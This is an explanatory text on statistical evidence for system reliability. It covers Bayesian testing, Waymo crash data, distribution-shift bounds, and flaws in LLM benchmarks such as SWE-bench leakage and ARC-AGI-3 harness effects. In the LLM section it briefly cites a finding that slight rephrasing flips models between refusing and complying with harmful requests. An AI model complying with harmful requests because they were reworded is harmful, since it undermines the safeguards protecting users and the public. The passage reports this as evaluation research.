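Systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, and one with a single input per day needs 1.3 years. Staged encounters save time in the same way, but only in testing for missed obstacles, because a detector can report a nonexistent obstacle at any moment of the drive. If such a false alarm can also cause an accident, for instance by making the car brake hard on a motorway, testing must cover the uneventful hours too.

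Combining several programs again raises the problem of independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs run once a second and vote on the answer, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. For very reliable systems, tests cannot show whether the programs fail independently. If joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test will most likely show none.

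Direct evidence against independence comes from less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input makes another's failure there more likely. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that different versions together are somewhat more reliable than one. Diversity is therefore worth having, but this evidence doesn't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

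### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem to combine test results with an assessor's prior beliefs about a system. If the assessor starts with no information and the system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing. A feasible test can support a much stronger claim only if the assessor already had good reason to believe it.

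An ordinary Bayesian calculation also requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, for example a confidence of θ that the detector's miss rate is at most ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose the developers want to claim a miss rate of at most b, which is higher than ε, after n independent encounters without a miss. A detector with a miss rate of p produces this result with probability (1 − p)^n. The least favourable prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε, because that is where a good detector is least likely to pass. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable detector is most likely to pass. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the claim is then at least

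θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

The table shows how much testing this formula requires for 95% confidence. For the miss rate, the assessor's prior statement uses a limit of 0.1% and the claim uses a limit of 1%. For the accident rate, the two limits are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Prior confidence in the stricter limit | Encounters without a miss | Accident-free hours |
|---|---|---|
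| 10% | 569 | 57 million |
| 50% | 326 | 33 million |
| 90% | 83 | 8.3 million |
| Rule of three, no prior | 300 | 30 million |

A prior confidence of 90% reduces the test to less than a third. At 50%, the method requires slightly more evidence than the rule of three because it assumes that the other half of the probability lies just above the limit. Unlike δ, the Bayesian figure is a probability for this particular detector, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

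The prior confidence has to come from evidence outside the test, such as the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all of n earlier products met their targets, an assessor with no other information should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own. A confidence of 90% requires eight successful products, all similar enough to the new one. Showing that each had a miss rate of at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 24,000 in total, and would save 217 encounters on the ninth. This is worthwhile only if the evidence comes from normal use of the earlier products.

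The formula also assumes that the miss rate stays constant and that the test encounters are representative of future ones. A test with even one miss requires a different calculation.

In a more powerful version, the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults. If an assessor is 90% confident of that, the expected miss rate after 300 encounters without a miss is at most 0.013%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. Such confidence can be reasonable for a short program that somebody has checked against a complete specification. Bensalem and colleagues consider it unlikely that learned models are free of faults, because failures in them are too easy to find. For a runway or obstacle detector, an assessor would therefore do better to state confidence in a low miss rate, as in the table, and accept a smaller reduction in testing.

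### Driverless cars

Road traffic has a less demanding target than aviation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times the aviation limit. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

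Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached the first distance. Waymo's safety data cover about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix and 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of this evidence comes from carrying passengers, so it could not inform the decision to let the cars on the road. Quartz (2026) put the total through March at over 220 million miles, which suggests about 50 million per quarter. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

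The record also includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on tucson.com, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after an oncoming car hit him. Waymo may well not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes that the other driver caused. With one death, Kalra and Paddock's test requires about 435 million miles.

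Less severe crashes are more frequent and give a clearer comparison. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities, a reduction of 95%. This implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the human rate were exact and the crashes independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%, and the same calculation gives an interval of 79% to 84%.

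These intervals allow only for chance, and the choice of human benchmark could matter more. Companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, so raw crash counts are not comparable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, therefore made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, using federal crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard.

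TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on this basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, a reduction of 68%. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate corresponds to some 64 crashes, which gives an interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction. The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged to qualify. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, the reduction would have been 37%. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

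TechSpot also cautions that the cars drove mostly on low-speed streets, not highways, and that the benchmark is an average that includes drunk and tired drivers. Quartz adds that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. A sober, experienced driver on the same streets would be a stricter benchmark. Even so, the reduction in injury crashes is large, and the figure IIHS found, 81%, is almost the same as Waymo's. The evidence is strong that the cars had fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operated.

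The crash rate reflects the whole vehicle, including its sensors and hand-written software, so it gives little evidence about the error rate of any one model. It is also an average over several years of software versions, and applying it to the next version requires an argument that the update made nothing worse. Crash data can also miss a problem the company already knows about. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

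## When operating conditions differ from the data

Suppose a runway detector makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, all of clear-weather approaches. By the rule of three, its true error rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. An airline then uses the detector at airports not included in the images, in snow, and with a newer camera. The bound still holds for clear-weather approaches seen through the old camera, but it does not cover the new conditions, and testing on more images of the old kind would not change that.

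New airports are not a problem if the developers drew the test airports at random from all those the detector will serve, because the new ones then come from the same distribution. The LARD collection was not drawn this way and is weighted towards busy airports. Snow is a bigger problem, because a clear-weather collection contains no snow-covered runways. A new camera can change the colours, sharpness and noise of every image. A collection can also miss most of a system's intended use from the start. Bougacha and colleagues point out that the first LARD collection covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

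### Inputs, class frequencies and answers

In a covariate shift, one kind of distribution shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Snow is an example. The developers had no pictures of snowy runways, but the correct box for such a picture would have been the same when they collected the data.

In other cases, the frequency of the classes changes. Suppose a model that detects occupied runways misses 5% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clear ones. On a test set in which half the runways are occupied, its error is 2.55%. In use, perhaps one runway in 1,000 is occupied, and the error falls to about 0.1% although the model is no better. About half of its alarms are now false, compared with about one in 1,000 on the test set. Developers can calculate both figures in advance if they know the new frequency and if the images within each class look the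 same as before.

The relation between input and answer can also change, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a 45-metre-wide runway directly from the image. With a 60-degree field of view, a runway 40 pixels wide is about 1,000 metres away. If the camera is replaced with one that has a 40-degree field of view, the same 40 pixels correspond to about 1,580 metres. The new images may look normal, so a check on the inputs alone may not reveal the mistake.

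### A bound that allows for a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended error bounds to changed conditions. For a model h that answers a yes/no question, they proved that

error in use ≤ source error + D + λ

The source error is h's true error in the conditions that produced the training data. D measures how much the inputs have changed. Any two models in the chosen family disagree on some share of the inputs, and that share can differ between the old conditions and the new ones. D is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The best single model for both conditions is h*, and λ is its error in the old conditions plus its error in the new ones.

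The proof takes three steps. In use, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most D higher than in the old conditions. In the old conditions, the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 1%, a D of 4% and a λ of 2%, the error in use is at most 7%.

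Developers can estimate D without labels. They take images from the old and new conditions and look for the classifier that best tells the two groups apart. Each candidate classifier flags the images on which a particular pair of models in the family disagree. D equals 1 minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two groups. If that classifier gets 48% of each group wrong, which is barely better than guessing, D is 4%. If it makes no mistakes, D is 100% and the bound is vacuous.

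For large networks, the bound has the same weakness as the VC bound. A flexible enough family can probably tell two cameras apart by faint differences in noise, so D would be close to 100% even if the new camera had no effect on the detector. Estimating D from finite samples adds a term that also grows with the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of one million and δ = 0.05, the published formula requires about 350 billion unlabelled images from each camera to reduce this term to 0.05.

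λ is a more basic obstacle, because nobody can measure it without labels from use. Imagine two futures in which the camera delivers exactly the same images, but every correct answer in one is the opposite of that in the other. The source error and D are the same in both futures. If h is always right in one, it is always wrong in the other, and only λ differs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point less drastically: even if D is zero, training on the old data may not be enough.

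If developers had labelled images from use, they could train a model on both conditions and take its combined error as an upper limit on λ. But they could also test the detector itself on those images, and if it made no errors on 300 independent ones, that would give an upper limit of 1% on its error rate. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for certifying a detector.

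Labelling a few images from use can also improve training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives a weight of α to errors on these images and 1 − α to errors on the old ones. For any model, the weighted error differs from the error in use by at most (1 − α)(D + λ). If D + λ is 6%, equal weights limit the difference to three percentage points. Raising α lowers this limit further, but makes the result depend more on which few images from use were labelled.

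Unlabelled images collected during operation can also help, and an aircraft can record them on every flight. According to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In the more favourable settings the paper describes, most of those examples can be unlabelled.

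### Importance weighting

If only the inputs have changed, developers can sometimes correct a measured error by giving more weight to the kinds of image that are more common in use than in the test data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test images show dry runways and 100 show wet ones, but half of actual landings are on wet runways. The detector gets 9 dry images and 10 wet ones wrong, a measured error of 1.9%. Each image's weight is the frequency of its kind in use divided by the frequency of its kind in the test data, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for dry runways and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for wet ones. The weighted error is (9 × 0.56 + 10 × 5)/1,000, or about 5.5%.

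This estimate is less precise than 1,000 images would suggest, because it depends mostly on the 100 wet ones. A common approximation, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, makes the 1,000 images equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. If only ten of the test images had been wet, the equivalent number would be about 40. The same loss of precision appears in error bounds. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a bound for importance-weighted classifiers that depends on the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. One version of this divergence is the logarithm of the average squared weight.

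The method fails for snow because, if 5% of landings are in snow and the data contain none, the required weight is 0.05 divided by zero. The error on those landings could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall error could be up to about five percentage points above the estimate. The method also assumes that the same input has the same correct answer in both conditions, and that the chosen groups capture what has changed. If the wet runways in the data were all photographed at noon and most wet landings are at dusk, the 5.5% figure may be badly wrong.

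Weighting can also have little effect on training, because a large network that classifies every training image correctly has zero weighted training error whatever the weights.

### Accuracy on new test sets

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep the conditions the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures closely (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time, and again paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, and the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

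The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A test-set bound computed from the original 10,000 test images would have put its true error below 2%.

The new test sets are too large for chance to explain the drops. Overfitting to the heavily reused original test sets is also an unlikely explanation. It should have affected the newest models most, but the ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the original ImageNet images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

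Recht and colleagues mainly suspect that the drop in accuracy comes from how people selected the images. The share of workers who choose a photograph as showing its class varies, and nearly all of them choose some photographs. When the new images matched the original ones on this share, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When the new images were only those that workers chose most often, it rose by 2.1 points. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. As few as ten workers judged each image, so the share is a noisy measure, and imperfect matching may explain part of the drop.

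Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which accuracy depends on a network's skill minus the difficulty of the images, measured on the scale of a normal distribution. On this scale, the best ImageNet model lost 0.36 standard deviations, and AlexNet, a much weaker network, lost 0.31. If a detector with an error of 0.1% lost a third of a standard deviation, its error would rise to about 0.3%. This extrapolates far beyond their data, but it suggests that small changes in the images can cause large relative increases in the error of very accurate systems.

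Larger changes can have larger effects. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten data sets with realistic shifts between training and test data. A model that finds tumours in tissue images was 93.2% accurate on images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on images from a new hospital. To check that the new conditions were not simply harder, Koh and colleagues sometimes trained a second model on a mixture that included images from those conditions. When the task was to find ears of wheat in photographs of fields, the second model scored 63.3% in the new regions, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without such images.

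Special training methods mostly did not help. Koh and colleagues tried three, including one that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. This method raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70% when the task was to recognise abusive online comments, but at the new hospital all three did worse on average than ordinary training. They chose the ten data sets because accuracy dropped substantially, and left out others where it did not, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different places. WILDS therefore shows that shifts can be serious, but it does not show how often they are.

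### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two networks with the same test score can also perform very differently under the same shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained one image network 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random starting point. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the altered images.

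D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the data and the test score do not determine which of many equally good networks training will produce. It differs from a fault that comes from a misleading pattern in the data. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network trained on those images is likely to learn the same habit. With underspecification, some of the networks may be sound, but the ordinary test does not distinguish them from the others.

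Another of their experiments resembles the case of the replaced camera. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type. The test had only 287 images from that fifth type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the greater variation among the ten networks. Although these were stress tests and not records of networks in service, they give developers a reason to repeat the snow and camera tests whenever they retrain a detector, even if its ordinary test score stays the same.

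### Scale, pretraining and varied data

D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 versions of a larger network that had been pretrained, meaning that it was trained on a general collection of about 300 million images before being adapted to a particular task. The larger network reached 86.2% on ImageNet and 55.5% on the pixelated images, where it scored almost three times as high as the smaller network. On images with altered contrast, accuracy still varied between versions, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test. These networks date from 2020, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

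Pretraining may help partly because a larger dataset covers more conditions. Millions of outdoor photographs probably include some of snow, but perhaps none of a snowy runway from the air. Developers may then find it hard to tell which conditions are new to a network trained on them.

A 2026 study shows the importance of varied training data for runway detection. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors of the same design, one on each of five image sources, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on every other source. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth images did best.

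The detector trained on all five sources also had several times as many training images as each single-source detector, so part of its advantage may come from the number of images. The number of images is a less likely explanation for the difference between the X-Plane and Google Earth detectors. All five sources are synthetic, and the experiment did not measure how much accuracy a detector loses on images from a real camera.

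### Limiting and covering the conditions

Engineers can restrict a system to conditions they have tested. They define these conditions, called the operational design domain, collect data that represent them, and check during use that the system stays within them. Bougacha and colleagues allow the aircraft to bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the approach but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. An aircraft's instruments can check such limits in flight. "Good weather" is harder to check unless the developers turn it into measurable limits, such as a minimum visibility.

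The size of a dataset is not enough to show that it represents the domain. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 images of each runway from each of the five sources, or about 147,000 images for nearly 980 runways. About 110,000 remained after they removed unusable images, because some camera positions were inside hillsides and some runways had badly degraded or missing markings in the source images. Removing such images is sensible, but it could leave too few approaches over hilly ground, which may well occur in use. Developers should therefore compare the images they removed with those they kept.

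Each additional condition also increases the test data needed. Three distance ranges, four runway surfaces and four light levels make 48 combinations. To show that the error is at most 1% in every combination, with an overall δ of 0.05, developers need about 690 independent images per combination, or 33,000 in total, with no errors on any of them.

Developers can add a safety margin by training on data from slightly beyond the boundary of the operating domain. The LARD detector trained this way found about 95% of the runways slightly outside the domain, while the one trained without the margin found just over half. However, the detector trained with the margin scored lower when only runways inside the domain counted.

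### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can check for conditions that the instruments do not measure, such as a dirty lens. Suppose 5% of images show snow, on which the detector always fails, and its error rate on the rest is 1%. Without a monitor, the detector is wrong on 5.95% of all images. With a monitor that flags 90% of the snowy images, unflagged errors fall to 1.45% of all images. This helps only if the aircraft can respond safely to an alarm. False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten images per second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

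The 90% would have to come from tests on snowy images and may not apply to fog or a cracked lens. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, meaning those from classes missing from the training data. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve, at a rate that holds for every situation considered.

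No algorithm can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs in general if they can look like familiar ones. Suppose every lit strip in the training images is a runway. In operation, all such strips may still be runways, which the monitor should accept, or most may be roads that look exactly the same from a distance, which it should flag. The training data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to determine which rule is correct.

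Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Without overlap, fully connected networks can learn to detect them if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images has more than seven million digits, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

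In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This is an improvement, but developers who do not know which case they face may not know when they have enough data.

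Even a perfect monitor of unfamiliar inputs would miss a change in the correct answers if the images still looked familiar. Detecting such a change requires labels for images from actual flights, which are unusually easy to get for a runway detector. After a landing, the airline can calculate the correct boxes from the aircraft's recorded positions and the runway's coordinates, as LARD does for its synthetic images. By comparing these boxes with the detector's output on a random sample of flights, it can find errors caused by any kind of shift, but only after the flights.

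## Testing large language models on unseen tasks

The error bounds above require a distribution of inputs, examples kept out of training and a criterion for counting errors. The developers of a runway detector can supply all three, but each is in doubt for a large language model, which people use for almost anything they can describe in writing.

No document sets out the inputs a large language model will receive. It may correct a student's essay and repair a company's software within the same minute, and people keep finding new uses for it after its release. Developers can sample last month's requests, but a bound computed from that sample holds only for similar requests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a finding that minor changes of phrasing made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20%. They argue that no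 finite test set can guarantee a model's behaviour in unlimited real use. This is true of a guarantee for every input, but a bound on average error needs only a representative sample. However, nobody knows what a representative sample of future uses would contain.

Examples the model has not seen are also hard to find. Training data cover much of the public web, including many test questions and their answers. A model's error rate on those questions is therefore partly a measure of its error on data it was trained on.

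Users care whether a whole task succeeds. If a task takes 100 steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, independently and with no way to correct itself, it completes the task only 37% of the time. Error bounds derived in advance for language models limit the error per token, so they are a poor guide to success on tasks, and evaluators test whole tasks instead.

### Leaked and faulty tests

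SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that OpenAI published in 2024. Its 500 problems come from real faults that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the old code, and its repair has to pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

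Engineers working with OpenAI examined 138 benchmark problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions, and the remaining 5.1% had various other faults. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only difficult problems, but the 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

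Leaked answers raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt gave little more than a problem's identification number. This is good evidence of leakage, but OpenAI does not say how many problems leaked or how many points they added.

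OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

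If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10.3 percentage points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. The model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass, so the faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

OpenAI conducted both audits, and it competes with the developers of two of the models it questioned. It published examples of the faults and leaks, which outsiders can check. The first audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

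### A benchmark of new games

Another approach is to write tasks that have never been public. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation published 25 games and keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed, which is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the human testers scored only 48% on average on the public games.

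The score for a level is the number of actions a typical successful person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, so results on the public games do not predict results on the hidden ones. In its two earlier benchmarks the public and hidden tasks were alike, and it believes models had trained on so many similar tasks that they hardly needed to adapt. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Gemini 3's reasoning used the earlier benchmarks' colour numbering, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A bound computed from the hidden games applies to other games the same studio might make under the same rules, which is a much narrower claim than one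 about general problem-solving ability.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. These two scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that passes each game position to the model and determines what it can remember from earlier moves. The table gives Astra's scores on the 55 games for testing commercial models.

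| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions: every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It measures what the model can do with its developer's memory system. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the two figures are not comparable.

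OpenAI had measured a similar effect in July. The official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. On the public games, OpenAI raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves. François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accepts general settings that are open to all customers but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 support this distinction, since a specially built harness raised its score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

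For a safety claim, the right harness is the one that users will get, because the tested system includes the harness and its settings.

The number of games also limits what can be concluded from the scores. If the 55 games are independent draws from all the games the studio might make, then by the kl bound the average score over all such games is at least about 42% with the Standard harness and 91% with the Provider Adapter, each with 95% confidence. Both bounds are corrected for picking the best of six effort levels.

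The format of the hidden games is now familiar, even if the games themselves stay hidden. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and the model scored 30.2% when the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain over the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, but they don't prove it. Developers of any later model, including Astra, could also have trained on such games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations.

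### Error bars for model evaluations

Developers often publish benchmark scores without indicating their uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set and calculates how much the score would vary between samples. The standard deviation of the score across samples, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score of p on n independent right-or-wrong questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

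Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM has 250 groups of ten, each of which is one school mathematics problem in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail in German too. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE = (1/n) · √( sum over groups of (sum of the deviations in the group)² )

where a question's deviation is its score minus the average score. If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they largely cancel and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as one question. On real MGSM results from Anthropic models, Miller found a clustered standard error 1.88 times the ordinary one, which makes the 2,500 questions worth about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

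When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can also analyse the difference on each question, a paired comparison. Both models tend to fail on the hard questions, so part of the variation cancels. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores,

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Their clustered standard errors are 1.6 and 1.5 points, and the correlation between their scores (r) is 0.37. The table compares three ways of calculating the uncertainty in Dreadnought's 2.7-point lead.

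| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| All questions independent, no pairing | 1.2 points | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Clustered, no pairing | 2.2 points | −1.6 to 7.0 |
| Clustered and paired | 1.7 points | −0.7 to 6.1 |

The first calculation makes Dreadnought look better. The other two account for the related questions, and their intervals include zero, so its lead could be due to chance. Pairing can also reveal a real difference. On MATH, another mathematics benchmark, the invented models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, so pairing narrows the interval as much as doubling the number of questions would.

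Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which adds another source of variation to their scores. *evalci* (2026) warns that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Evaluators can reduce this variation by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the variance of the overall score. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

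Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes no randomness in the answers. With the randomness from his other example and one answer per question, the benchmark needs about 3,900 questions.

Evaluators don't appear to have adopted these methods widely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. Even a correct error bar accounts only for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, not for leaked or faulty questions.

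### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

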